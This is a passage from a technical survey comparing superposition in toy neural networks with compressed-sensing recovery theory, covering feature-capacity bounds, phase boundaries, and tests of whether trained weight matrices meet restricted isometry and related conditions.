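The ReLU readout is one possible decoder, so if no decoder can recover the features from m dimensions, the toy network can't either. A lower bound on m is therefore also an upper bound on superposition. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues apply one such bound to a network ReLU(W₂W₁x − b), which may use different directions for storing and reading features. Assuming that the output is always within a small distance ε of x and that W₁ satisfies restricted isometry of order k, they conclude that m must be at least of order k log(n/k).

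Their proof turns the network into an exact decoder. The decoder keeps the k largest entries of the network's output and looks for values on those k positions that reproduce the activations. If ε is small enough, the k positions are the true support and the values are exact. The result then follows from Do Ba and colleagues' lower bound for stable recovery.

This proof has two gaps. The largest outputs identify the support only if every active value is large compared with ε, but values in the toy model can be arbitrarily close to zero. The bound of Do Ba and colleagues also requires a decoder that tolerates weak activity in all features, but the constructed decoder handles only exactly sparse inputs.

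The conclusion still holds, but only because restricted isometry alone implies it. Restricted isometry keeps the images of well-separated sparse vectors apart and inside a ball of fixed radius, so the same kind of packing argument that gave the earlier lower bounds applies directly to W₁. The theorem therefore limits matrices with restricted isometry, whether or not the features can be read out accurately from the network.

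Garg and colleagues prove a stricter cap on features per dimension for a network that must read every sparse input accurately with a one-step threshold. Such a network needs at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) dimensions, for any W. But training minimises an average error, which neither theorem limits.

### Fixed density and a fixed number of active features

The bound contains k, whereas the toy model fixes the density p. Since k is about pn, Elhage and colleagues substitute pn for k and obtain

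m ≥ c·n·p·log(1/p), or n/m ≤ 1/(c·p·log(1/p)),

for some constant c. At a fixed density, the permitted number of features is therefore proportional to m. They call this good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, though the cap rises quickly as features become rarer.

Limited precision leads to the same linear growth with no assumption about W or the decoder. For on-or-off features, the set of active features carries

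H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per feature. If each dimension has 256 distinguishable values, the activations carry at most 8m bits, by the kind of count that Shi and colleagues use for distinguishable messages. In a large layer, a decoder can identify the active features on most inputs only if nH(p) is at most about 8m. This permits about 99 features per dimension at a density of 1 per cent and about 700 at 0.1 per cent.

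How does this fit with the claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features? That claim fixes k instead of p. The approximate threshold for basis pursuit, m ≈ 2k ln(n/m), then gives

n ≈ m·exp(m/(2k)).

With k = 64 and m = 4,096, n is about 3 × 10¹⁷. If only 64 features are active on an average input, each has a density of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a typical feature would probably not occur even once in ten trillion tokens of text. The two claims are compatible because the number of features grows exponentially only if their density falls exponentially.

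Real features differ in density, and the distribution of densities determines which case is closer. Suppose the i-th most common feature has density proportional to 1/i^α. If α is greater than 1, the densities have a finite sum, so the average number of active features stays bounded as n grows, and n can be exponential in m. If α = 1, the average number of active features grows as log n, and under the same approximate threshold n grows roughly as the exponential of √m. In both cases, nearly all the extra features are extremely rare.

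### Features per dimension at the recovery threshold

The exact threshold for basis pursuit with random directions has no unspecified constant. For each density, the Donoho–Tanner formula gives the smallest ratio m/n at which recovery typically succeeds, and the inverse of that ratio, n/m, is the number of features per dimension. The rough formula in the table comes from replacing n/m with n/k in m ≈ 2k ln(n/m).

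| Density p | Rough formula 1/(2p ln(1/p)) | Exact threshold, signed features | Exact threshold, nonnegative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 106 | 119 |
| 0.01% | 543 | 763 | 834 |

At these densities, the rough formula is about a third too low for signed features, because n/k is several times larger than n/m. The toy model's features are never negative, so the last column applies to it.

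At a density of 0.1 per cent, basis pursuit could recover about 430,000 signed features from 4,096 random dimensions. The example layer has nearly the same density but only 65,536 features, less than a sixth as many.

### How features share the dimensions

When directions overlap, no feature has a whole dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

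where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to unit length and the sum includes j = i. It equals 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others and 1/2 for each member of an isolated opposite pair. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this quantity capacity. Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions are identical, and they report the bound

Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ rank(W) ≤ m.

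A comment by Fred Zhang, published with the web version of the work by Elhage and colleagues, leads to a short proof. The leverage score of feature i is the largest share it can have of the squared inner products with any one direction u:

τᵢ = max over u of ⟨wᵢ, u⟩² / Σⱼ ⟨wⱼ, u⟩².

Choosing u = ŵᵢ makes this ratio equal to Dᵢ, so Dᵢ is at most τᵢ. The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which gives the bound. Equality holds when the directions divide into perpendicular blocks and are evenly spread within each block.

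The bound does not limit the number of features, since their shares can become arbitrarily small. If the example layer spread its directions evenly, each feature would have a dimensionality of 1/16. A feature's dimensionality depends only on W, so we cannot tell from it whether a decoder can read the feature.

### What the trained networks hold

Elhage and colleagues measured packing by training networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at a range of densities. They estimated the number of stored features by summing the squared lengths of the feature directions, since a stored feature has a squared length of about 1 and an ignored one about 0. This slightly overcounts features in arrangements such as the pentagon, where longer directions compensate for the negative bias.

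As the density fell, the number of features per dimension levelled off at one and again at two, where the network stored about 30 and 60 of the 400 features respectively. The second plateau covered a wide range of densities, and its features formed opposite pairs. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported replicating this plot independently.

Geometry helps to explain the second plateau. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, and m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors reach this maximum. A network can therefore store at most two features per dimension without positive interference.

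Without a bias, representing more than two features per dimension causes error even when only one feature is active. In a regular pentagon, a feature at value 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The total squared error is 0.19 per feature, or 0.95 over all five. A square represents four features without this error but ignores the fifth, which gives a squared error of 1. The pentagon is only slightly better, although a negative bias can increase its advantage.

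The dimensionalities of individual features also cluster at a few values:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

A network with 30 dimensions combines several of these arrangements in perpendicular blocks, so features in different blocks don't interfere. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' work, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later added that the structure often became cleaner when the network had more features to fit in or trained for longer.

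Elhage and colleagues caution that the small blocks may be specific to this model. Shi and colleagues report that a network with a quadratic activation function, studied by Scherlis and colleagues, favours one large block in cases where the ReLU network forms several small ones. In the quadratic network, sharing dimensions can lower the loss only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. On-or-off features meet this condition at densities below about 21 per cent.

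The trained networks can now be set beside the threshold for nonnegative features:

| Trained network | Density | Features stored per dimension | Basis pursuit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features of unequal importance, 2 dimensions | 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 features of unequal importance, 2 dimensions | 10% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 equal features, 2 dimensions | 5% | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 400 equal features, 30 dimensions | second plateau | 2.0 | more than 2.0 below 28% density |

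All the measured values are at or below the threshold, but the five-feature networks could not have exceeded 2.5 features per dimension. The equal-feature pentagon is also the best of several training runs, because gradient descent often missed the best arrangement in two dimensions. In the larger network, the threshold would allow all 400 features, or 13.3 per dimension, at densities below about 1.6 per cent.

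Elhage and colleagues also found that doubling m doubled the number of features learned, and that n had little effect once it was much larger than m. This agrees with the linear growth at fixed density, but it is weak evidence for the recovery bound because any network that fills its space with small independent blocks would show the same growth.

### Why the two counts differ

Toy networks can represent more features per dimension when they are judged by mean squared error, which is a much more lenient standard than exact recovery. For example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold 4,096 opposite pairs of features. With no bias, the network misreads a pair only when both of its features are active. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the network explains about 97 per cent of each feature's variance. But an average input has about ten misread pairs, and the network recovers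 the whole vector on fewer than one input in 25,000.

A better decoder could not fix these errors, because opposite features with values 0.7 and 0.4 produce the same activations as the first feature alone at 0.3. If the 8,192 directions were random, nonnegative basis pursuit would typically recover the whole vector at any density up to about 28 per cent, so learning W has made exact recovery much worse.

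Learning W helps the network's own decoder because it keeps most features apart. With random directions at the same size and density, the readout ReLU(WᵀWx) has a larger squared error than a readout that always returns each feature's mean. The learned W arranges features in opposite pairs, so each feature interferes with only one other, and the ReLU removes that interference unless both are active. This arrangement is worse for basis pursuit, which benefits from spreading every feature over all the dimensions.

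Restricting the readout to one step sharply lowers the number of features per dimension if every reading must be accurate. Under Vompa's bound for random directions, all errors stay below 0.5 with 99 per cent probability. With 4,096 dimensions and a density of 0.1 per cent, the bound permits about eight features per dimension, compared with 106 for basis pursuit on signed features. At a density of 1 per cent it permits fewer than one, so there would be no superposition. A limit on average error is again less strict. In the example layer, with sixteen features per dimension, a one-step readout with a bias explained about 94 per cent of the variance.

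The number of active features also varies between inputs, which lowers the number of features that allows exact recovery. The effect is small in a large layer. At 1 per cent density, a layer with 4,096 dimensions reaches the signed threshold at an average of about 670 active features, with a standard deviation of about 26. With 30 dimensions, the nonnegative threshold is an average of only 5.7 active features, and about 7 per cent of inputs have ten or more, so keeping failures rare requires a large margin.

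With very few features, the threshold barely predicts whether recovery succeeds, because the transition is gradual and some inputs fail below the threshold while others succeed above it. For five features at a density of 5 per cent, about 98 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature. Nonnegative basis pursuit recovers a single active feature exactly for any number of different unit directions in the plane, so the limit of 6.0 features per dimension does not apply to these inputs.

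How far these effects cancel is unknown, so the thresholds in the table neither limit the toy network nor predict what it will learn. Shi and colleagues propose a measure with an explicit recovery standard, the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that a decoder from a stated class can recover to a stated R², divided by m. For opposite pairs and a required R² of 0.95, the toy model's ReLU readout achieves a packing degree of 2 at densities up to about 9 per cent. No linear decoder recovers any of these features to that accuracy.

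### Superposition and scaling in larger models

More recent work measures how the loss changes with the width m instead of counting stored features. Shi and colleagues describe one such study by Liu et al. (2025), a different team from the one that built transformers as sparse solvers. Liu et al. argue that the loss is proportional to 1/m in a toy model with strong superposition. If the feature directions are spread evenly, the average squared overlap between two features is about 1/m. The squared interference when reading a feature therefore falls as 1/m if the features are independent and their density is fixed.

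Their simulations support this prediction in the regime they studied. When the densities follow a steep enough power law with exponent α, the geometry changes and the loss falls approximately as m^(−2(α−1)) instead.

Liu et al. then compared the prediction with open-weight language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The loss fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to 1 but differs from it by more than twice the stated uncertainty. They also examined the lengths and overlaps of the token directions in the output layer, and found that token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1. Shi and colleagues point out that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but don't establish what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network.

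The number of features in a layer also can't be inferred from the exponent, because interference falls as 1/m whether there are ten features per dimension or a thousand. For scale, GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension. Only one token comes next at each position, so the average density is about 0.002 per cent. At that density, basis pursuit could recover far more than 65 features per dimension. But the output layer has to rank possible next tokens, which is easier than recovering a full vector of feature values.

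Networks may also store and compute different numbers of features under the same loss. With squared error, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues store two or more features per dimension. In the experiments of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described earlier, a network with 50 neurons trained on squared error computed only 50 of 100 functions. With every higher power of the error they tested, from 2.5 to 8, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 functions, or two per neuron. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish a general rule, since the tasks and architectures also differ.

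## Phase changes in toy networks and the recovery transition compared

As features become rarer, the number of features that the toy networks store per dimension rises unevenly, levelling off at one and again at two. Elhage and colleagues call abrupt changes of this kind phase changes. Compressed sensing also has a phase transition, at the Donoho–Tanner curve. If the two were the same phenomenon, the recovery theorems would predict when a trained network starts to use superposition.

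### Ignored, shared or given its own dimension

To isolate the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and lowered the density of both features from 100 to 1 per cent. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

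The network had one dimension for two features. It could store only the first, only the second, or both in opposite directions. It stored only the more important feature when the features were dense and both when they were rare. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp.

Networks with three features and two dimensions behaved similarly, although the features can share a dimension in two ways. The extra feature can form an opposite pair with one of the others, or the other two can form an opposite pair and leave the extra feature its own dimension.

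### The boundary for two features in one dimension

We can derive the boundary by comparing the losses of the three solutions. Let p be the density of each feature and r the importance of the second relative to the first, and let active values be uniform between 0 and 1.

With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature exactly. Its best output for the second is a constant equal to the mean, which the bias supplies, so the loss is r times the variance of a feature:

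r(p/3 − p²/4).

With W = (0, 1), the loss is the same without the factor r. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the network makes an error only when both features are active, which has probability p². It then outputs the difference for the larger feature and zero for the smaller, so both outputs are wrong by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, and the loss is

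(1 + r)p²/6.

Sharing therefore has the lowest loss when p is below 4/7 and

2p/(4 − 5p) < r < (4 − 5p)/(2p).

| Density p | Second feature ignored if r is below | First feature ignored if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

The two limits meet at r = 1 when the density is 4/7, or about 57 per cent, and sharing is never best above that density. Below 16 per cent, sharing is best over the whole range of importance that Elhage and colleagues plotted. For rare features the lower limit is about p/2, because the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p, while the error added by sharing is proportional to p².

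Elhage and colleagues take some hope from these sharp boundaries, which imply that under some conditions a network has no superposition at all. Those conditions are narrow when features are rare. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison of p with p² to show that, when features are independent, equally important and rare, a network without superposition can always lower its loss by storing one more feature opposite an existing one.

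At each boundary, two loss functions cross. The lowest loss is continuous there, but its slope changes suddenly and the best W jumps from one solution to another. Physicists call this a first-order transition. Elhage and colleagues found another such transition in networks that store five features as a pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the pentagon deformed and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, leaving the rare feature out.

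The calculation compares only three fixed solutions, whereas training can adjust the weights continuously. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for all weights in a version of this network without biases. He found that the best weights can move smoothly from ignoring a feature to sharing, which explains why the measured diagram is blurred near the point where the three regions meet.

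McGrath also found a fourth regime, when features are dense and both important, in which the two weights are each about 1/√2. The network then outputs the average of the two values for both features. With equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. This is less than the p/3 loss from ignoring a feature without a bias and, when p exceeds 4/7, also less than the loss from sharing. But adding a bias lowers the loss from ignoring a feature to exactly p/3 − p²/4, so the simple average then has no advantage. The fourth regime therefore seems to depend on the missing bias.

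### Testing the parallel

Elhage and colleagues write that the parallel with compressed sensing "is suspicious", while admitting that the connection is not obvious. The two kinds of transition differ in most respects:

| | Toy-network boundary | Donoho–Tanner curve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the W that minimises the loss | whether decoding succeeds for a random W |
| Axes | density and relative importance | m/n and k/m |
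| Outcome | how the network stores one feature | whether the decoder recovers the whole vector |
| Size | abrupt even with two features | sharp only as n grows |
| Cause | two loss functions cross | random fluctuations average out |

Density p gives the vertical coordinate on the recovery plot, because k/m is about pn/m. The diagram for two features in one dimension then lies on the vertical line m/n = 1/2, but the plot has no axis for relative importance.

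The thresholds differ even when there are two features per dimension. The comparison between ignoring a feature and pairing it with another also applies to each pair in a larger network, so pairing equally important features becomes worthwhile once density falls to 57 per cent. Nonnegative basis pursuit with random directions typically succeeds only below 28 per cent. At 57 per cent, an average input has more active features than dimensions, so in a large layer no decoder could usually recover all their values. The network still shares dimensions because sharing only has to give a smaller squared error than guessing a constant.

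The two-feature network also lets us distinguish a change in the encoder from a failure of decoding. Suppose the features are equally important and we decode the activation with nonnegative basis pursuit. Just below 57 per cent density, the best of the three solutions is W = (1, −1), and the decoder recovers the vector unless both features are active, so it succeeds on 1 − p², or about 67 per cent, of inputs. Just above 57 per cent, W = (1, 0) and its mirror image tie for the lowest loss. With W = (1, 0), the decoder succeeds only when the second feature is inactive, on 43 per cent of inputs. The success rate drops because W changes, since for either fixed W it varies smoothly with density.

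### What moves the toy boundaries

The recovery curve is the same for many kinds of random matrix. The toy networks have no direct equivalent of this, because W is learned in training rather than chosen by the experimenter. We can still ask whether their boundaries persist when the rest of the model changes.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the diagrams, reported that they look quite different with different activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues then derived the diagram for their quadratic network, whose neurons square their inputs. This network has to compute the sum Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. If κ is their kurtosis, which here is the average of xᵢ⁴, the expected loss is

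(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩².

The first sum measures how far each feature's contribution is from the correct one, and the second measures interference. Rarer features have a larger κ, so interference matters less relative to the first sum.

Scherlis and colleagues rewrite this loss in terms of Cᵢ, the capacity (or dimensionality) of feature i. With the best choice of lengths, a small increase in the capacity of feature i lowers the loss at the rate

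2[(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

This rate explains why features share dimensions only when their kurtosis is above 3. Above that value, the benefit shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so it is better to divide dimensions among features of similar importance. Below it, the benefit grows with Cᵢ, so the most important features get whole dimensions and the rest get none. At κ = 3 the benefit is constant, and for equally important features, every division that uses all the dimensions is equally good.

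The density at which κ equals 3 depends on how the active values are distributed. It is 60 per cent if they are uniform on an interval centred on zero and 21 per cent for on-or-off features. With the values that Elhage and colleagues used, shifted to have mean zero, it is about 41 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for pairing in the ReLU network.

The two networks differ more in how they respond to importance. In the quadratic network, with six features in three dimensions, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others always gets its own dimension, however rare the features are. Scherlis and colleagues found that in the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues, features can share a dimension even when one is orders of magnitude more important than the others. They also found a wide region where capacity stays close to 1/2, which presumably reflects features stored in opposite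 pairs, whereas capacity in the quadratic network changes steadily.

When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squaring in their own network with ReLU or with GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, the phase diagram kept its general shape, with a jump from ignored to fully represented at high density and a region of sharing at low density. That shape is therefore fairly robust to the choice of activation function, but the position of the boundaries is not.

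Comparing this sensitivity with the universality of the recovery curve is slightly unfair, because changing the activation function changes the decoder, and the recovery curve also moves with the decoder. A better comparison keeps the decoder fixed and changes the distribution of the active values. The success of basis pursuit depends only on the support and signs, so its curve doesn't depend on the distribution of magnitudes. In the two-feature ReLU network, replacing uniform values with on-or-off values makes the loss from sharing (1 + r)p² and the loss from ignoring the second feature r(p − p²). With equal importance (r = 1), sharing then gives the lower loss only below a density of 1/3, compared with 4/7 for uniform values.

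### Transitions in large trained networks

Among toy networks, those with many features come closest to the recovery transition. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU toy model with 10,000 features of equal importance and density. When the network was narrow, the feature directions split into two groups, one with lengths near zero and the other with substantial lengths, even though the features were statistically identical. As the width m increased, the share of features represented rose continuously, reaching 100 per cent at a critical width.

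To explain this, Guo and colleagues treat interference as Gaussian noise and assume that all r represented features have equally long directions. Leaving a feature out costs its variance, whatever the width. Storing it costs an interference error that, for rare features in a wide enough layer, is proportional to

(k²r / (n²m)) log(n/k),

where k is the average number of active features. Because this error applies to each of the r features, the total interference grows as r², while the saving from storing features grows only as r. The best r is therefore a compromise that increases with m until it reaches n, and no jump is needed. The critical width grows as k log(n/k), the same rate as the number of measurements in compressed sensing.

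But the shared growth rate doesn't show that the network has reached the Donoho–Tanner curve because, as Guo and colleagues note, a single thresholding step on a fixed dictionary has a similar limit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for on-or-off features active at random, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) has the correct support with high probability when k is up to order m/log n. They assume that the overlaps between directions are small and that WWᵀ is nearly a multiple of the identity.

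The constants also differ. With 64 active features among 65,536, the critical width k log(n/k) is about 440 dimensions if we set its unspecified constant to one. Nonnegative basis pursuit with random directions typically needs about 540. Vompa's bound for a one-step readout with every error below 0.5 requires about 8,400. Training may therefore favour storing every feature in a layer far too narrow for a one-step readout to recover each value reliably. This comparison is rough because the constant in the critical width depends on how much the active values vary.

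Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width increases when some features are more frequent than others, even if the average number of active features stays the same. Their theory reproduces the trends in the trained networks but is an approximation, not a proof.

Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, prove a result about training for one-bit compression, in which the network keeps only the sign of each compressed value. For sparse Gaussian data, gradient descent converges to a solution that ignores the sparsity and performs no better than on dense Gaussian data. For other distributions, they give evidence of a critical sparsity. For data denser than this, the best encoder is a random rotation, which mixes all the inputs, and for sparser data it is the identity up to reordering, which mixes none. Sparsity has the opposite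 effect in the ReLU toy model, where features share dimensions more as they become rarer. Kögler and colleagues also prove that adding a denoising function to the decoder lowers the loss, and a suitable decoder with several layers lowers it further.

Measured diagrams can also contain boundaries caused by unfinished training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, which do not need superposition. In the first set of runs, about 8 per cent of features were still classified as superposed at 5 per cent density, and about 82 per cent at 1 per cent density, because the networks were under-trained. Any diagram that extends to very low densities needs a similar control, with as many dimensions as features.

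### An experiment that would join the two

The direct test is to use the trained W as a fixed measurement matrix. For each k, the test would draw vectors with k nonzero entries, compute their activations and try to recover the vectors with several decoders, such as the network's own ReLU readout, approximate message passing and nonnegative basis pursuit. Repeating this for networks of different shapes would give a map of recovery success over m/n and k/m for each decoder, which could be compared with the map for Gaussian matrices. No decoder can recover a feature whose direction has length zero, so a second map should include only the features that the network represents.

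For a network that stores all its features as perfect opposite pairs, we can predict the result for basis pursuit. Here n = 2m, and recovery fails whenever both members of any pair are active. With k features chosen at random, the expected number of such pairs is about k²/(4m), so the success rate is approximately

exp(−k²/(4m)).

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the share of inputs that succeed falls from 90 per cent at 42 active features to 50 per cent at 107 and 10 per cent at 194. With Gaussian directions, the threshold would be about 2,290. The k at which half the inputs succeed grows only as √m, so k/m tends to zero as the layer grows, and the pairs have no fixed Donoho–Tanner-type curve. A trained W with more than two features per dimension might behave quite differently, and is the case most worth testing.

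No published study appears to have produced such a map for several decoders. Borobia and colleagues come closest, with 400 small trained networks and 40 released dictionaries from larger models, which they compare with random matrices of the same shape. They examine linear readouts with and without a threshold. They don't run a linear program on the released dictionaries, so their analysis doesn't show how many features basis pursuit could recover from the same matrices.

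## Whether learned weight matrices meet the classical conditions

Most of the limits calculated so far for the example layer assume either random directions or the best possible arrangement, but training guarantees neither. Training adjusts all the directions together to reduce a loss on particular data, so the entries of W depend on one another and on the inputs. The columns can also differ in length, and related features may point in similar directions.

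The universality theorems of Oymak and Tropp and of Abbara and colleagues require independent entries or a uniformly random row space, so they do not cover learned weight matrices. They also show only that most matrices of a given kind allow sparse recovery. An engineer who draws a bad matrix can draw another, but someone studying a trained network has to test the one matrix that training produced.

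### Why a full check is out of reach

Deciding whether a matrix satisfies restricted isometry with a given k and δ is NP-hard, as is computing the constants themselves. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proved this independently of Tillmann and Pfetsch. Both proofs divide W by a number large enough that the result stretches no vector. The upper inequality then always holds, and the lower one holds for some δ below 1 exactly when every k columns are linearly independent. A fast test for restricted isometry would therefore also give a fast way to compute the spark, which is an NP-hard problem.

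The values of δ in these proofs are extremely close to 1, whereas the recovery theorems need a δ below about 0.707. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) closes this gap by proving hardness for every δ between 0 and 1. The hardness proof for the null space property has a similar gap. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that it is hard to decide whether a null vector can have all of its magnitude in k entries, but recovery depends on whether it can have half of its magnitude there.

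Certifying the restricted isometry property (RIP) is NP-hard in the worst case, but coherence may be enough to certify other matrices when k is small. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) therefore considers certifiers that accept most random matrices with the property and never accept a matrix without it. For Gaussian matrices, checking coherence, the largest overlap between two columns, meets this standard for k up to about √(m/log n).

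For larger groups of s columns, Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) give evidence in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* that certification takes time of about n^(s²/m), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. They choose a sparse vector x and remove most of each row's component along x from a Gaussian matrix. The new matrix shrinks x far too much to satisfy restricted isometry, so a certifier has to distinguish it from an ordinary Gaussian matrix. They show that low-degree polynomials in the entries cannot distinguish the two. Extending this result to all algorithms depends on a conjecture that such polynomials match the best algorithms for problems of this kind.

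Certifying 64 active features in the example layer involves groups of 128, for which s²/m is 4. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ sets of four features, before counting logarithmic factors. A matrix whose individual entries look random can therefore still contain a small group of nearly dependent directions that no practical test would find.

### Tests that a computer can run

Several cheaper tests give partial answers:

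| Test | What it can refute | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence μ | restricted isometry with any δ below μ | that recovery fails when μ is large |
| Distribution of pairwise overlaps | that the directions resemble random ones | that no larger group is dependent |
| Singular values on sampled supports | restricted isometry, from one bad support | restricted isometry, from any feasible number of good ones |
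| Recovery of planted sparse vectors | the null space property, from one failure | recovery on supports and signs not tried |

An analyst can improve the coherence test by first multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix that makes all the singular values of W equal. Without noise, this doesn't change what basis pursuit returns, but it can greatly change the overlaps. The coherence was 0.9 in the earlier construction, where all storing directions shared a large common component. Shrinking that component makes the overlaps small again.

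Linear programming gives a recovery guarantee at least as strong as the one from coherence. For each feature i, one linear program maximises zᵢ over all z with Wz = 0 and ‖z‖₁ ≤ 1. If α₁ is the largest of these n maxima, the absolute values of any k entries of a vector in the null space of W sum to at most kα₁ times the vector's ℓ₁ norm. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every vector with k < 1/(2α₁) active features, whatever the lengths of W's columns.

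But this test has the same limit as coherence. In the example layer, if we project the vector with a single 1 in position i onto the null space of W, the i-th entry q of the projection is at least 15/16 for at least one i. The squares of the other entries sum to q − q², so the magnitudes of those entries sum to at most √(n(q − q²)). Hence α₁ is at least about 1/67, and the test cannot certify more than 33 active features.

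An analyst can test recovery directly by choosing a sparse vector x, computing Wx, running basis pursuit and comparing the output with x. The dual certificate doesn't depend on magnitudes, so if basis pursuit recovers one vector, it also recovers every other vector with the same support and signs. Varying the supports and signs is therefore more informative than varying the magnitudes.

Tropp's exact recovery condition covers all sign patterns on a given support S. If each inactive direction is approximated by a least-squares combination of the active ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than 1. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (2021) describes the condition as a guarantee for both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit. The condition can be stricter than basis pursuit needs. With 64 active features and random directions in the example layer,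 the largest sum is about 1.1, so the condition fails, although basis pursuit should recover every such vector.

For a one-step readout of on-or-off features, an exact worst-case test is tractable. No weights and bias can read feature i reliably if some average of activation vectors with the feature on equals an average of activation vectors with it off. The averages of on-or-off vectors with at most k ones are simply the vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that sum to at most k. Borobia and colleagues use this fact to find the k at which feature i becomes unreadable with one linear program:

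κᵢ = min over z of max(Σⱼ zⱼ⁺, 1 + Σⱼ zⱼ⁻), subject to Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼwⱼ = wᵢ and |zⱼ| ≤ 1,

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of zⱼ. A threshold can read the feature in every input with at most k active features exactly when κᵢ > k. In the example layer, this would take 65,536 programs with about 131,000 variables each.

### What trained matrices look like

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues fail the classical conditions. Feature directions in opposite pairs have a coherence of 1, so neither coherence nor restricted isometry guarantees recovery of even one active feature. Directions in a regular pentagon have a coherence of 0.81, which guarantees recovery of one active feature. These networks still recover their features well on average.

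Borobia and colleagues use a measure that averages over features. Suppose a reading direction b has inner product 1 with wᵢ. The leverage score hᵢ, introduced earlier, is the largest share that feature i can have of the squared inner products with any one direction. The squares of b's inner products with all the features therefore sum to at least 1/hᵢ, of which interference makes up at least 1/hᵢ − 1. If W has rank m, the leverage scores sum to m, so the total interference satisfies

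Σᵢ (1/hᵢ − 1) ≥ n²/m − n,

with equality when every hᵢ equals m/n. Dividing the right side by n(n − 1) gives the floor, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is the square of the Welch bound. A matrix exceeds it only through leverage dispersion, meaning that some features have smaller leverage scores than others.

Earlier work treated closeness to this floor as a sign that training had found an efficient arrangement. The random baselines contradict that reading:

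| Matrices | Interference of the best linear readout, relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Seven random Gaussian matrices, shaped like the released ones | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Toy networks trained on the fourth power of the error | 1.0001–1.0006 |
| Toy networks trained on squared error | 18.6–32.3 |
| 40 released matrices from larger models | 1.0055–1.2018 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 |

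The toy networks in the table have between 50 and 400 dimensions and twice as many features. Those trained on squared error have columns of very different lengths. A short column can lie within the convex hull of the others, like the short third direction in the earlier basis pursuit example, and then no threshold can read its feature reliably when other features are active. For networks trained on the fourth power of the error, the advantage over an untrained matrix falls from 42 per cent at 50 dimensions to the 18 per cent mentioned earlier at 400.

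The released matrices are 24 sparse-autoencoder decoders, whose columns are the learned feature directions, and 16 weight matrices from the MLP layers of LFM2.5-350M. Borobia and colleagues scaled all columns to unit length before measuring them. The highest ratio, 1.2018, comes from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, where the decoder has the same shape as the example layer. The ratio at that model's last layer is 1.0178.

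A 20 per cent increase in average squared interference is modest, but the excess falls mainly on features with low leverage. Each of the 40 matrices has a feature that no threshold can read reliably once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix. Random matrices of the same shapes reach this point with 4 to 40 more active features. These are worst-case results for one-step readouts, and they don't determine where basis pursuit fails.

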